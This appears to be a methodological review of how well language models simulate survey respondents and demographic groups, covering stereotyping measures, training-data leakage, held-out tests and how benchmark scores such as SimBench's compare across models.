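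A tester can lower the stereotyping index without improving the simulation, because random answers reduce the share that any attribute explains. Bang and colleagues found that a higher temperature, instructions to be diverse and longer backstories all made simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues less correlated, mainly by making the answers more random. With these methods, Qwen's simulated people were only 33% to 59% as consistent as humans when answering the same question twice. A lower index therefore indicates a better simulation only if the simulated people still give stable answers.

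In Pew's September 2026 study, Smith and colleagues compared the answers of digital twins with the results of high-quality polls, and checked how the results varied by AI model. They found exaggerated group differences and nearly universal answers. These could be the same two faults that Bang and colleagues measured, since a nearly universal answer leaves hardly any spread within a group. The large errors for Republicans and Black adults are harder to interpret, because the model could have either exaggerated a group's distinctiveness or missed it.

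### Ranking the groups

The simplest way to check the direction of differences between groups is to rank the groups by how strongly they support something, rank them again by the support the model predicts, and correlate the two rankings. In the age example, the reversed predictions would have a correlation of −1 and the exaggerated ones +1.

The survey's ranking of groups partly reflects sampling noise. If 44% of one group and 47% of another support a policy, samples of 50 people from each will put the groups in the wrong order 38% of the time. With 500 people from each, this falls to 17%. A tester therefore needs to know what correlation a perfect model would get, which depends on how much the survey's ranking would change with different respondents.

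Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, ran such a test on Pew data with 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as age and party. Sampling noise limited the highest achievable correlation to between 0.81 and 0.86. The model's answers reached only 0.06 to 0.11, so sampling noise does not explain the low correlation. The average of the other groups' answers to the same question was again a much more accurate prediction than the model's answer. For groups defined by age and party, the average distance from the survey results was 0.133 with this method and 0.300 with the model.

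The predictions of the model, Mistral-7B, barely depended on the group. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed them by less than 2% of their average error. On one question, the actual answers of people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 points, but the predictions for the two groups differed by only 1.7 points. Mistral-7B is small and old, and Robbani read its answers from token probabilities, so this is weak evidence about current models answering in other ways.

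The model did contain some information about the groups. Robbani found places in its internal activations where groups with similar opinions also had similar representations, with a correlation of up to 0.63 with the survey. That comparison averaged opinions over hundreds of questions, so it can show that two groups usually agree but not which one favours a particular policy more. A simple predictor that Robbani trained on these activations came closer to the survey than the model's own answers did, but it was no better at ranking the groups on individual questions.

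*When Synthetic Users Fail* includes a version of the ranking test that checks whether the model identifies the group with the strongest view, which a marketing team might want to know. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, it picked the wrong group in 50% of the US cases and 72% of the World Values Survey cases. These rates should also be compared with a baseline, because a wrong choice matters little if the groups hardly differ, and guessing is right half the time when there are only two groups. The errors in the size of the gaps are more serious. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, but Sonnet's simulated respondents differed by 74.

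### Do models flatten groups or caricature them?

Boelaert and colleagues concluded that models vary their answers too little between groups. Da Silva and colleagues found that Mixtral-8x7B's median distance between cells on the happiness question was 0.033, only 29% of the 0.115 for people. *When Synthetic Users Fail* concludes that models turn groups into caricatures, which does not necessarily contradict Boelaert and colleagues' conclusion.

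Boelaert and colleagues argue that a model often gives nearly the same answer for everyone, so its error for a group depends mainly on how far that group is from this default answer. In some of their tests, this distance explained over 90% of the variation in errors. If a model always predicts 50% support, it will seem to represent whichever group is near 50%, and that group changes from question to question. They call this "machine bias" to distinguish it from a consistent preference for one group, such as liberals.

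Part of the conflict comes from the word "flattening", which can mean that groups are too similar to each other or that people within a group are too similar. Bang and colleagues' models made parties too different from each other and members of the same party too similar. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* also found both stereotyping and "insufficient individuation", among other distortions, in the same simulated people, even though the model had each person's answers to over 500 earlier questions.

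The elicitation method can make the same model exaggerate some group differences and erase others. Suppose a model has exactly the right percentages for two groups but always gives the most likely answer. If 45% of one group and 55% of the other support a policy, all simulated respondents in the first group will oppose it and all those in the second will support it, turning a 10-point gap into a 100-point gap. If the true figures are 55% and 75%, all simulated respondents in both groups will support it, and the 20-point gap will disappear. The 28-point gap between the parties on the gun-access item would also disappear.

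Asking for percentages, which should avoid this problem, doesn't remove the exaggeration. On the World Values Survey, Llama-3.3-70B's median stereotyping index fell from +0.14 with single answers to +0.05 with percentages, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's stayed at about +0.10. On the US survey, Sonnet's index was slightly higher with percentages. Asking for single answers therefore seems to explain much of Llama's exaggeration but very little of Sonnet's.

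The elicitation method also affects adaptability, partly because of sampling noise. Da Silva and colleagues either read the model's probabilities directly or drew one answer per respondent. Drawing answers adds noise, so even if a model gave every group identical probabilities, the groups' answers would appear to differ somewhat. The researchers advise comparing compression and exaggeration only between results obtained with the same elicitation method.

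The choice of attributes probably also matters. Boelaert and colleagues' profiles didn't mention party or ideology, while the largest exaggerations in the US data involve political views that the prompt stated outright. Describing someone as "very conservative" gives the model an obvious stereotype to follow, but "employed, married and 45" suggests much less about how happy that person is. Stated political views can't be the whole explanation, because the 74-point gap between education levels came from prompts without any political information, and Mistral-7B hardly changed its answers even when the profile included party.

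The clearest evidence is that models compress group differences on some topics and exaggerate them on others. Da Silva and colleagues found that, before any fine-tuning, the models compressed the differences in all 26 combinations for happiness and political ideology. For religious attendance and trust, they exaggerated the differences in nine of 26. Only one of those nine had a structure correlation above 0.1, so most of the extra differences were between the wrong groups. Ratto likewise found that the models erased differences in access to services and other everyday experiences, but exaggerated some differences by education, sex and race.

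The polling company Verasight ran four studies in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* and concluded that simulations can recover the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions. The simulations failed on almost everything else, and they also failed when Verasight broke the results down by group.

A tester could separate these explanations by running the same model on the same items with and without political views in the profile, and by asking for both single answers and percentages. The results should include the gap for each item and attribute, because averages can hide gaps that the model understates or exaggerates. For example, if two real gaps are 10 points each and the model predicts gaps of 2 and 18 points, its average gap is correct even though each prediction is off by 8 points.

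## Testing on questions the model cannot have seen

A language model trained on news coverage of Pew's 2017 gun survey could reproduce both parties' figures on the gun-access item without simulating respondents. It would score well on that item, including on the gap between the parties, but might fail on a question that no pollster has asked.

*Leakage* occurs when the correct answers get into a model's training data. For an exam-style benchmark, this usually means that the training data includes the questions and the answer key. Survey results leak more easily because survey organisations want people to read them. The same percentage can appear in a report, dozens of news stories and an encyclopedia article, often broken down by party, age or race, so removing the benchmark's own files from the training data wouldn't remove the percentage. Results from earlier surveys can also reveal the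 answers. If a pollster repeats a question every two years and opinion moves slowly, a model that recalls the last result will be nearly right about the next one.

Leakage mainly inflates group-level scores. A model could recall individuals' answers only if it had memorised their records, which are often public but appear in far fewer places than the group percentages.

### Recall, general knowledge and inference

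A model can arrive at the right percentage in different ways, and some uses need more than others:

| What the model does | Example | When this is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls a published figure | It reproduces Pew's 44%, 15% and 40% for the NRA item | You want a result that somebody has already published |
| Knows the general state of opinion | It knows that Democrats tend to favour stricter gun laws, and estimates their answer to a new question about background checks | You want to forecast how a country or a well-studied group will answer a new question on a familiar subject |
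| Infers a new group's answer | It estimates how divorced Catholic gun owners would answer, although nobody has published their views | You want to know about groups or subjects with no published results |

It is fair for a model to use general knowledge. A human analyst would also start from what earlier polls found, and a test that ruled this out would be too strict for a forecaster. But a model could score high on old Pew questions entirely through recall, and a company that wants to know what young rural women think of a new drink needs a model that can infer their answers.

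### Asking for the percentage directly

One cheap check is to ask the model what percentage of the population would choose each option, without any personas, and compare its answer with the simulated respondents'. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, did this for questions on which people can tick several options. The main results cover Americans' media use, recent events in Americans' lives, and the issues that concern Germans, who could pick at most two. Three models each simulated up to 500 people per question, describing each person by four demographic attributes. The errors are the average gap between the predicted and real percentages for each option:

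| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Simulated respondents tick options | 12.39 points |
| The model estimates the population's percentages directly | 6.27 points |
| Simulated respondents give a probability for each option | 5.34 points |

(The last figure is after Doudkin scaled down the German probabilities to respect the limit of two options.)

The direct estimate beat the ticked options for all nine combinations of model and question. It also beat the simulated respondents' probabilities for five of the nine, though it was slightly worse on average. A close match with published totals therefore doesn't show that a model is simulating individuals, since the same model can often match those totals at least as well without simulating anyone. This conclusion goes against Doudkin's disclosed commercial interest in synthetic panels.

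A model that estimates a survey result directly may be recalling the published figure or making an educated guess. When Doudkin named the survey, asked for the published figures and allowed "unknown" as an answer, the models declined all 180 times. When Doudkin instead required a best recollection, two models gave figures, and their average errors fell from 7.65 to 7.11 points and from 8.84 to 7.27. But naming the survey made some estimates worse. The estimated share of people who had been victims of a crime rose from 8.4% to 10.1%, further from the true 3.9%. The models may have partly remembered the results, but they probably weren't reproducing a memorised table.

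The same check works for differences between groups. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) used a survey of four European countries in which adults under 35 were lonelier than those aged 65 and over. In France, the older group scored 1.00 lower on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9. GPT-5.6 Terra's simulated respondents had a gap of only 0.23, but when the researchers asked the model directly for each age group's distribution, the gap was 0.95. Mistral Small 4's simulated older people were lonelier than its young people, the reverse of the survey result. For both models, direct estimates of the age gap were more accurate than simulation in all four countries. Simulation was more accurate for the third model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, partly because it underestimated both groups' loneliness by similar amounts in France and Italy.

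### Groups with no published results

Many surveys release their individual records but publish tables only for broad groups. A tester can use the records to calculate how a narrower group answered, a result the model is unlikely to have seen.

Doudkin did this with an American election survey, choosing three groups whose answers differed a lot from the national figures. One was women over 65 in the South with a four-year degree. Repeating the national figures for each group gave an average error of 7.00 points. Asking the model directly about the group gave 7.47, and simulating its members gave 7.65, even though each comparison used whichever of two simulation methods had the lower average error. Simulation was therefore no better than ignoring the group, although it had looked useful on the national questions. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which are not among the strongest,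 and the results were uneven. For the older women, Haiku's direct estimate was off by 2.90 points, compared with 5.93 for the national figures.

A follow-up with 30 more groups helps to explain the failure. The simulated respondents' probabilities were again less accurate than the national figures, with errors of 6.08 points for Haiku and 5.09 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared with 4.85 for the national figures. But the models predicted fairly well which groups were more likely to choose a given option. For the typical option, the correlation between predicted and real group differences was 0.79 for Haiku and 0.86 for Gemini. Their main error was to overestimate an option for every group or underestimate it for every group.

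That kind of error is easy to correct if you know some groups' real answers. Doudkin used ten groups to estimate one correction per option, and the errors on the other groups fell to 4.42 and 2.77 points. So the models' predictions contained some information about these groups beyond the national result. The analysis is exploratory, though. The groups were chosen to differ widely, which raises the correlations, and Doudkin didn't compare the corrected predictions with a regression fitted to the same survey.

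### Holding out dates, wordings and topics

The most common way to prevent leakage is to use questions that people answered after the model's *training cutoff*, the date of the newest text in its training data. If the model also can't search the web, it has no access to the exact result, but its training data may include an earlier result for the same question. The last figure published before the cutoff is therefore an essential baseline.

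A drop in accuracy after the cutoff doesn't prove that the earlier scores came from recall, because opinion may have changed. Comparing models with different cutoffs helps. Suppose one model's training data ends in 2024 and another's in 2026. The newer model's error is 2 points smaller on questions from 2023 and 5 points smaller on questions from 2025. General improvement probably explains 2 points of each gap. The other 3 points on the 2025 questions could come from training on the survey results or from training on news of that year's events, and only the news is a legitimate advantage.

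If a survey question is new, the model cannot have learned its results in training. For its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, the polling company Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions, put them to 2,000 American adults, and used a language model to generate answers for the same people. In a stricter version, researchers commit to their predictions before anyone sees the human results. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) is a preregistered study of this kind, and it cites a benchmark for predicting a large set of experiments before their results are revealed. However, each set of questions works only once, because later models can learn the published results.

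Rewording an existing question is much cheaper but is a weak test. In Doudkin's three unpublished groups, changing phrases such as "visited an emergency room" to "went to a hospital emergency department" lowered the average error of the simulated probabilities from 8.1 to 7.3 points, so the models clearly didn't depend on the original wording. But a model that has memorised a published result can probably still reproduce it when the question is reworded, so stable accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. A large drop in accuracy would be more informative, as long as people understand both wordings the same way.

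For models trained on survey answers, testers also need to hold out whole topics or surveys. If the training set has one question about abortion and the test set has another, the model may only need to copy the answer to the first. Suh and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on the General Social Survey, which is a stronger check than new questions from the same Pew panel would be. However, even when a survey is held out of the fine-tuning data, its results may still be in the internet text that the model learned from first.

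### Missing answers, missing years and new questions

*AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) shows how much accuracy depends on which data are held out of training. The study used answers that 68,846 people gave to 3,699 General Social Survey questions between 1972 and 2021, and reduced each question to two answer options. A small language model, Alpaca-7B, converts the text of each question into a list of numbers. A second model, trained on the survey, learns similar lists for each respondent and each year, then combines the three lists to predict the chance that the respondent agrees.

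One study tested a model on three tasks, holding out about a tenth of the data at a time. In the first, the model fills in answers that some respondents didn't give. In the second, called *retrodiction*, it predicts the answers for a year in which the survey didn't ask the question. That year can come before, between or after the years when it did. In the third, the model predicts answers to a question without having seen anyone's answer to it.

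| Task | AUC for individual answers | Predicted percentages within 5 points of the real ones |
|---|---|---|
| Missing answers | 0.868 | 91.9% |
| Missing years | 0.862 | 73.6% |
| Questions never asked | 0.701 | 17.5% |

On questions never asked, the model still ranked people somewhat better than chance, but its predicted percentages were poor. Only 34.3% were within 10 points of the real figures. For comparison, if the real percentages were spread evenly from 0 to 100, predicting 50% every time would be within 10 points for 20% of questions.

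Predicting a missing year is much easier because the model has seen answers to the same question from other years. Its average error was 3.8 points. Where results from at least two other years were available, a simple trend line through them did about as well, with an error of 3.0 points. With only one other year, the model's error was 5.1 points. Kim and Lee don't describe a baseline that simply repeats that one result, so it's hard to tell how much the model added.

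They also withheld whole modules of related questions, in case the model was relying on near-duplicates. The share of percentages within 5 points barely changed, at 72.8%.

When prompted with a person's demographics and ten related answers, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than Kim and Lee's model on the questions never asked (70.3% against 67.2%, using the 2018 survey). The questions were new to Kim and Lee's model, but GPT-4o's training data could have included the survey's published results.

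### Current events and elections

A question about last week's news is likely to be absent from a model's training data, and the event may be absent too. Verasight argues that models have learned a lot about Americans' views of Donald Trump from the thousands of poll results published about him, but do badly on novel questions. In Pew's study, Smith and colleagues found large errors in synthetic surveys overall and examined "timely and topical" questions separately. Other testers should also report such questions separately, since an average over mostly familiar questions can hide failures on new ones. They also need to decide whether to describe the event in the prompt. Without a description, the test may measure whether the training data covered the event more than whether the model can predict people's reactions.

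Elections make a good test because the result doesn't exist yet when the model predicts it, and because the result is not another survey. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 competitive races. For each state, the researchers drew 1,000 personas from a population model adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's party identification figures. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6-sol for each persona's voting probabilities and froze the forecasts five weeks before the election.

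| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the two-party margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Correct winners | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

(An 8.3-point error in the margin between two candidates is an error of about 4 points in each one's share. The figures use preliminary returns.)

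Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits from this result. Freezing the forecasts in advance limited its influence on the outcome, but Verasight still chose the method it tested. The evidence that polls are better is also weaker than 14 races might suggest, because much of the gap comes from the lean towards Republicans, which the races share. If you subtract each method's average lean, the typical errors are about 6 points for the synthetic respondents and 5 for the polls, a difference that could easily be luck. The safest conclusion is that a strong model, with help from real election and survey data, didn't beat ordinary polling.

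The synthetic respondents mostly got the direction of differences between demographic groups right but understated their size. They were least accurate for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Party and past votes are least useful for predicting these people's answers, so a model has to infer more.

### When opinion has moved

An old survey can also make a good model look bad. OpinionQA's surveys date from 2017 to 2021, and a model released in 2026 was trained on a lot of newer text. Suppose 44% of people gave some answer in 2017 and 54% would give it today. A model that predicts 54% would be scored as 10 percentage points off despite being right about the present, while one that had memorized the 2017 figure would get a perfect score but mislead anyone using it to estimate current opinion.

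If the prompt doesn't mention a date, both predictions are reasonable. The tester should therefore state when the survey took place, as Li and colleagues did by asking about "late 2022". The model may still use what it learned about later years, and the date may also help it recall the published result.

A better test uses the same question from two different years and scores the predicted change, which detects a model that gives the same answer for every year. If support rose from 44% to 54% and a model predicts 50% and then 51%, its average error is only 4.5 points, but it has missed nine tenths of the change.

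When a test compares an earlier survey result with a later one, both should come from the same survey organisation. Kim and Lee matched General Social Survey questions with other pollsters' versions from the same year and found that the results differed by 11.2 points on average. A tester who compared one pollster's 2017 figure with another's 2026 figure could easily mistake a difference in method for a change in opinion. For years in which the General Social Survey didn't ask a question, the predictions of Kim and Lee's model differed from other pollsters' results by 12.0 points, only slightly more than the 11.2-point difference for the real survey.

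### Dating the survey and the model

The tester should note when people answered the survey and when the results became public. Results for the whole population may come out months before the individual records, so a model's training data could include the national figure but not the records needed to calculate a small group's answers. The tester should also note when earlier surveys asked the same question.

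Fieldwork can last long enough for opinion to change partway through. Pew Research Center describes a case in which a war began during fieldwork. Splitting the sample into the first and second weeks of the war would have left very large margins of error, and the people interviewed in different weeks might not have been comparable. It is usually better to leave out a question about such an event than to treat the survey as having a single date.

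The tester should record the model's exact version, its training cutoff, the date of the predictions and whether the model could search the web. A name like "gpt-4o-mini" can point to different versions over time. Doudkin identified the version only after collecting the data, and so made no claims based on its training cutoff. Saving the version with each reply would have avoided this. It has to be done at the time, because the provider may later move the name to a newer model.

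## Comparing results from benchmarks with different questions

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 58.9% of answers correctly on the US General Social Survey and 27.7% on the World Values Survey, using the same kind of prompt. These scores are not directly comparable because the US items have two to four answer options, while most of the World Values Survey items have ten. Random guessing gets 39.2% on the first survey and 15.4% on the second.

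Benchmarks differ in other ways too. Each row of this table keeps the predictor the same and changes one feature of the benchmark:

| What changes | Predictor | Effect on its score |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options, from two to ten | Random guess | Exact match falls from 50% to 10% |
| Consensus, from a 60/20/10/10 split to 40/30/20/10 | Most common answer for everyone | Exact match falls from 60% to 40% |
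| Gap between two groups, from 4 to 28 points | Midpoint for both groups | Total variation distance rises from 0.02 to 0.14 |
| Group size, from 500 to 50 people | The true percentages for the NRA item | Average distance rises from 0.02 to 0.08 |
| Measure, from alignment score to SimBench score | Uniform guess on a 40/30/20/10 split | 0.83 out of 1 becomes 0 out of 100 |

### How the mix of items changes a total

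Suppose benchmark X has 80 two-option items and 20 five-option items, while benchmark Y has 20 two-option items and 80 five-option items. Two models get these shares of individual answers right:

| | Two-option items | Five-option items | Total on X | Total on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 75% | 35% | 67% | 43% |
| Model B | 70% | 45% | 65% | 50% |

Model A scores the same on each type of item in both benchmarks, but its total is 24 points lower on Y. It scores higher than the other model on X and lower on Y, because it comes out ahead only when more than two thirds of the items have two options.

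This happens with real models. On SimBenchPop, where models predict the answers of whole samples, Hu and colleagues found an average total variation distance of 0.247 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 0.277 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On SimBenchGrouped, which covers narrower groups, the distances were 0.270 for Qwen and 0.247 for Llama. Qwen is therefore ahead overall if at least 43% of the cases come from SimBenchPop. The actual share is 53%, partly because Hu and colleagues took up to 500 questions from each dataset. If they had taken at most 300, the share would have been 42% and the two models would have been about level, assuming their averages on each part stayed the same.

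### Some questions are much easier to predict than others

SimBench's 20 datasets vary widely in difficulty. The best models scored about 60 on OpinionQA, but some of them scored below zero on the joke ratings in Jester and on the moral dilemmas in MoralMachine.

Hu and colleagues also used a regression to estimate how each dataset and model affected the errors on SimBenchPop, controlling for how evenly people's answers were spread. Other things being equal, the error, measured as total variation distance, was 0.22 higher on Jester than on OpinionQA. This difference is larger than the average error of the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 0.191. Moving from OpinionQA to GlobalOpinionQA, another set of opinion questions, added 0.067 to the error, while moving from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Llama-3.1-405B added only 0.037. The regression explained just 17% of the variation in errors, so most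 of it depends on things that the name of the dataset doesn't capture.

Consensus affects which kind of model looks best. To measure how evenly people's answers are spread, Hu and colleagues used *normalised entropy*:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of people who chose option $k$, and $K$ is the number of options. The entropy is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers are evenly spread across the options. A 90/10 split on a yes/no question has an entropy of 0.47, and a 40/30/20/10 split has an entropy of 0.92.

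In a comparison of 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions, the instruction-tuned versions scored up to 40 points higher on questions where people largely agreed. This advantage shrank steadily as people disagreed more, disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8 (roughly a 76/24 split on a yes/no item), and then became a disadvantage. Whether a benchmark favours base or instruction-tuned models therefore depends on how much people disagree on its questions.

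Hu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning trains models to settle on one answer, which makes them worse at representing disagreement. That is plausible, but part of the pattern would appear even if base models had learned nothing about people, because a model that always gives nearly equal percentages is close to the truth whenever people are evenly divided. Answers were also elicited differently from base and instruction-tuned models.

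Scores also depend on which groups a benchmark tests. When the prompt specified a group instead of the general population, the average score of five leading models fell by 9.9 points for groups defined by religiosity but by only 1.2 points for groups defined by gender. That 8.7-point difference is larger than the 6-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differed a lot, so the drops would probably be smaller on an ordinary survey.

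The subject of the questions can matter even more for individual-level predictions. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, GPT-4.1-mini's question-specific predictions accounted for 13.4% of the variance on policy items but only 0.4% on others. More random answers to the other items don't explain this gap, since stable, question-specific differences between people made up 49.7% of the variance on those items, close to the 55.7% on policy items. The model therefore captured about 24% of the variance it could have captured on the policy items and less than 1% on the rest.

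If the two kinds of item have similar total variance, this model would score about 12 points on a benchmark with 90% policy items and about 2 on one with 10%. The comparison doesn't show whether the personas lacked the information needed for the other items or the model failed to use it. Either way, a good result on political questions is very weak evidence of how well a model will predict the same people's answers on other subjects.

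### One name, several sets of items

Two papers can both report results "on OpinionQA" without having a single question in common. The name has covered at least these sets:

| Where | Items | Whose answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues, main tests | 1,498 | US adults and 60 groups | Alignment score |
| Santurkar and colleagues, imitation test | 500 on which groups often disagree | 22 groups | Alignment score |
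| Suh and colleagues | The same 500 | The same 22 groups | Earth mover's distance |
| Meister and colleagues | 100 drawn at random from those 500 | Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and white people | Total variation distance |
| Huang and colleagues | 385 | US adults | Equivalent number of people |
| Hu and colleagues, SimBenchPop | 500 drawn from 736 | US adults | SimBench score |
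| Hu and colleagues, SimBenchGrouped | 984 pairs of an item and a group, from items on which groups differ | Groups of at least 300 people with one shared attribute | SimBench score |
| Hwang and colleagues | Items on 15 topics | 100 individuals per topic | Exact match |

Scores that measure different things can look similar. The best SimBench score on OpinionQA was about 60, and Huang and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o was equivalent to a sample of about 58 people. These numbers are close by coincidence, because the first is a percentage reduction in error and the second is a sample size.

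Even subsets chosen in the same way can give different results. In SimBench, the errors vary around the regression's predictions with a standard deviation of about 0.16. If OpinionQA's items vary that much, the average over 100 random items has a standard error of 0.016, and the same model's averages on two separate draws would typically differ by about 0.02. That is almost as large as the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Haiku in Meister and colleagues' results (0.229 against 0.254), although their averages also cover several groups and two other datasets. The gap between the two models is more reliable than this suggests because both answered the same items, but comparing either figure with one from a new draw would be risky.

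Results reported under the same dataset or survey name can come from different sets of questions. GlobalOpinionQA has 2,556 questions in its original form, 500 in SimBench and 100 in Meister and colleagues' benchmark. Results "on the World Values Survey" can come from the 239 items of WorldValuesBench, the 31 used by Taday Morocho and colleagues, the 16 in *When Synthetic Users Fail* or the four used by da Silva and colleagues.

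### Does dividing by a baseline solve the problem?

The SimBench score divides a model's error by the error of a uniform guess, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 100. This should make easy and hard items more comparable, but the same error can still produce very different scores. Suppose a model's percentages are off by 8 points on each of two yes/no items. On the first, people split 52/48, so a uniform guess is off by only 2 points and the model scores −300. On the second, people split 90/10, so a uniform guess is off by 40 points and the model scores 80.

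The dataset averages that Hu and colleagues use instead prevent such extreme scores. For item $i$ in dataset $D$, the score is

$$S_i = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}_i}{B_D}\right)$$

where $\text{TVD}_i$ is the model's error and $B_D$ is the average error of a uniform guess over all the items in the dataset. If the two yes/no items made up a dataset, $B_D$ would be 0.21 and the model would score 62 on both.

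This is more sensible, but an item's score now depends on which other items are in its dataset. The same 8-point error scores 20 if $B_D$ is 0.10 and 80 if $B_D$ is 0.40.

Dividing by a baseline also changes how much each dataset counts. Averaged over all $N$ cases, the score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_D n_D \frac{\bar E_D}{B_D}\right)$$

where $n_D$ is the number of cases from dataset $D$ and $\bar E_D$ is the model's average error on them. An error of a given size therefore counts four times as much in a dataset where $B_D$ is 0.10 as in one where it is 0.40. The datasets on which people are most evenly divided get the most weight.

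SimBench's score and the average distance can rank models differently. Gemma-3-27B-IT scores higher than Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (18.33 against 16.56), although its average distance is worse (0.272 against 0.263).

A benchmark's average also depends on how many cases each dataset has. GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on a questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes that has 22 cases, which adds about 0.2 points to its SimBenchPop average. If every dataset counted equally, it would add 3.1 points. Neither weighting is obviously right, since equal weights would make those 22 cases count as much as 500 from OpinionQA.

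Measuring scores against a uniform guess makes only the bottom of the scale comparable across datasets. The highest achievable score still differs because some datasets have much noisier human figures. SimBench's gambling questions average 17 responses each, while its OpinionQA items average 5,339. If 75% of people would choose one of two gambles, a model that predicted exactly 75% would score about 66 on average with 17 responses and about 98 with 5,339. A model could therefore look much worse at predicting gambles than opinions even if it predicted both perfectly.

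A stronger baseline, such as the question marginal, would give models no credit for predicting what most people think. Hu and colleagues preferred the uniform guess because any other baseline contains some information about the answers, which would make a score of zero harder to interpret. A uniform guess suits a forecaster who has no survey data, but you can't tell from the resulting score whether the model captures anything specific to particular groups.

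Rescaling has the same limits when researchers combine very different tasks. *OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines 23 tasks that involve simulating people, including conversations and role-play as well as survey-style questions, into an index by putting each task's score on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaging the results. A gain of 0.1 then counts the same on every task, even if it is easy to achieve on one and nearly impossible on another. The paper also reports that its 8-billion-parameter model came first or tied for first on eight tasks, more than any leading general-purpose model. Counting first places avoids the problem of unequal gains, but the count still depends on which tasks are in the index, and this model's largest gains were on conversational and social tasks.

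### Do more capable models predict opinions better?

Published results seem to conflict on whether larger or more capable models score higher. Hu and colleagues found that SimBench scores generally rise with model size. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 scored −0.15 with 8 billion parameters, 16.56 with 70 billion and 28.40 with 405 billion. Among eight models, SimBench scores had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

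*When Synthetic Users Fail* concludes that more capable models still don't beat a demographic lookup and still exaggerate differences between groups. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* simulated 15 social science experiments and found that GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash all misrepresented people's answers more than the weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did.

The conflict mostly disappears when you separate the measures. In this table, higher is better for the SimBench score and exact match, and lower is better for the rest:

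| Weaker and stronger model | What the score measures | Weaker | Stronger | Is the stronger model better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and 405B | SimBench score of written percentages | −0.15 | 28.40 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku and Opus (2024) | Distance of written percentages | 0.254 | 0.226 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku and Opus (2024) | Distance of 30 answers in one reply | 0.309 | 0.325 | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B | Exact match on the US survey, single answers | 49.6% | 56.9% | Yes |
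| Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B | Divergence of tallied single answers on the US survey | 0.056 | 0.072 | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | Stereotyping index on the US survey, percentages | +0.059 | +0.104 | No |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and three leading models | Exact match for individuals in 29 domains | 38.2% | 39.3–41.8% | Yes |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and three leading models | Error of tallied answers in 15 experiments | 0.125 | Up to 0.164 | No |

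The stronger models in these comparisons do better at predicting individuals and at writing down a group's percentages. They do worse when researchers tally sampled answers, because their answers vary too little. Meister and colleagues give the clearest evidence for this explanation, because they keep the models and questions the same and change only the elicitation method. When they switched from percentages to 30 written answers, the error rose more for the stronger model in each pair. It rose by 9% for GPT-3.5 and 21% for GPT-4, and by 21% for Claude Haiku and 44% for Claude Opus.

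Huang and colleagues, who also sampled answers, found something similar. On their OpinionQA items, GPT-4o could stand in for the most human respondents, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, came third.

Some measures magnify the effect of a model's answers varying too little. Researchers often report the effect of an experiment as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If a model gets the difference right but its answers vary only a quarter as much as people's, its estimate of $d$ is four times the correct value. In the 15 experiments, the average error in $d$ was 0.80 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and between 1.25 and 3.90 for the three leading models. Most of this error could come from the lack of variation, so it's weak evidence that the leading models were worse at predicting the direction of an effect. All four models got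 the direction right in 79% to 83% of cases.

The paper attributes the lack of variation to post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to be a helpful assistant. Its comparison can't isolate this cause because the four models come from several developers and differ in many ways. SimBench offers some support: Hu and colleagues estimated that instruction tuning lowers the score by 1.7 points by making the predictions less spread out. They estimated that it also raises the score by 6.5 points through effects such as better instruction-following. Both estimates rely on strong assumptions about cause and effect.

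Differences between the questions could explain some of the remaining disagreement. About 9% of SimBenchPop consists of factual questions, for which a model has to predict how many people will pick each answer. More knowledgeable models have an advantage on these, which may contribute to the correlation with MMLU-Pro. The 15 experiments measure how people react to a particular scenario, and they don't involve demographic groups.

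SimBench includes models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, so much of the improvement it records is from very weak models to fairly good ones. Within the Gemma 3 family, the instruction-tuned models with 12 and 27 billion parameters scored nearly the same (18.6 and 18.3). Among base models, Llama 3.1 scored lower with 70 billion parameters (1.2) than with 8 billion (4.1). Neither SimBench nor the other studies show that further gains in general ability would keep making the predictions of today's best models more accurate.

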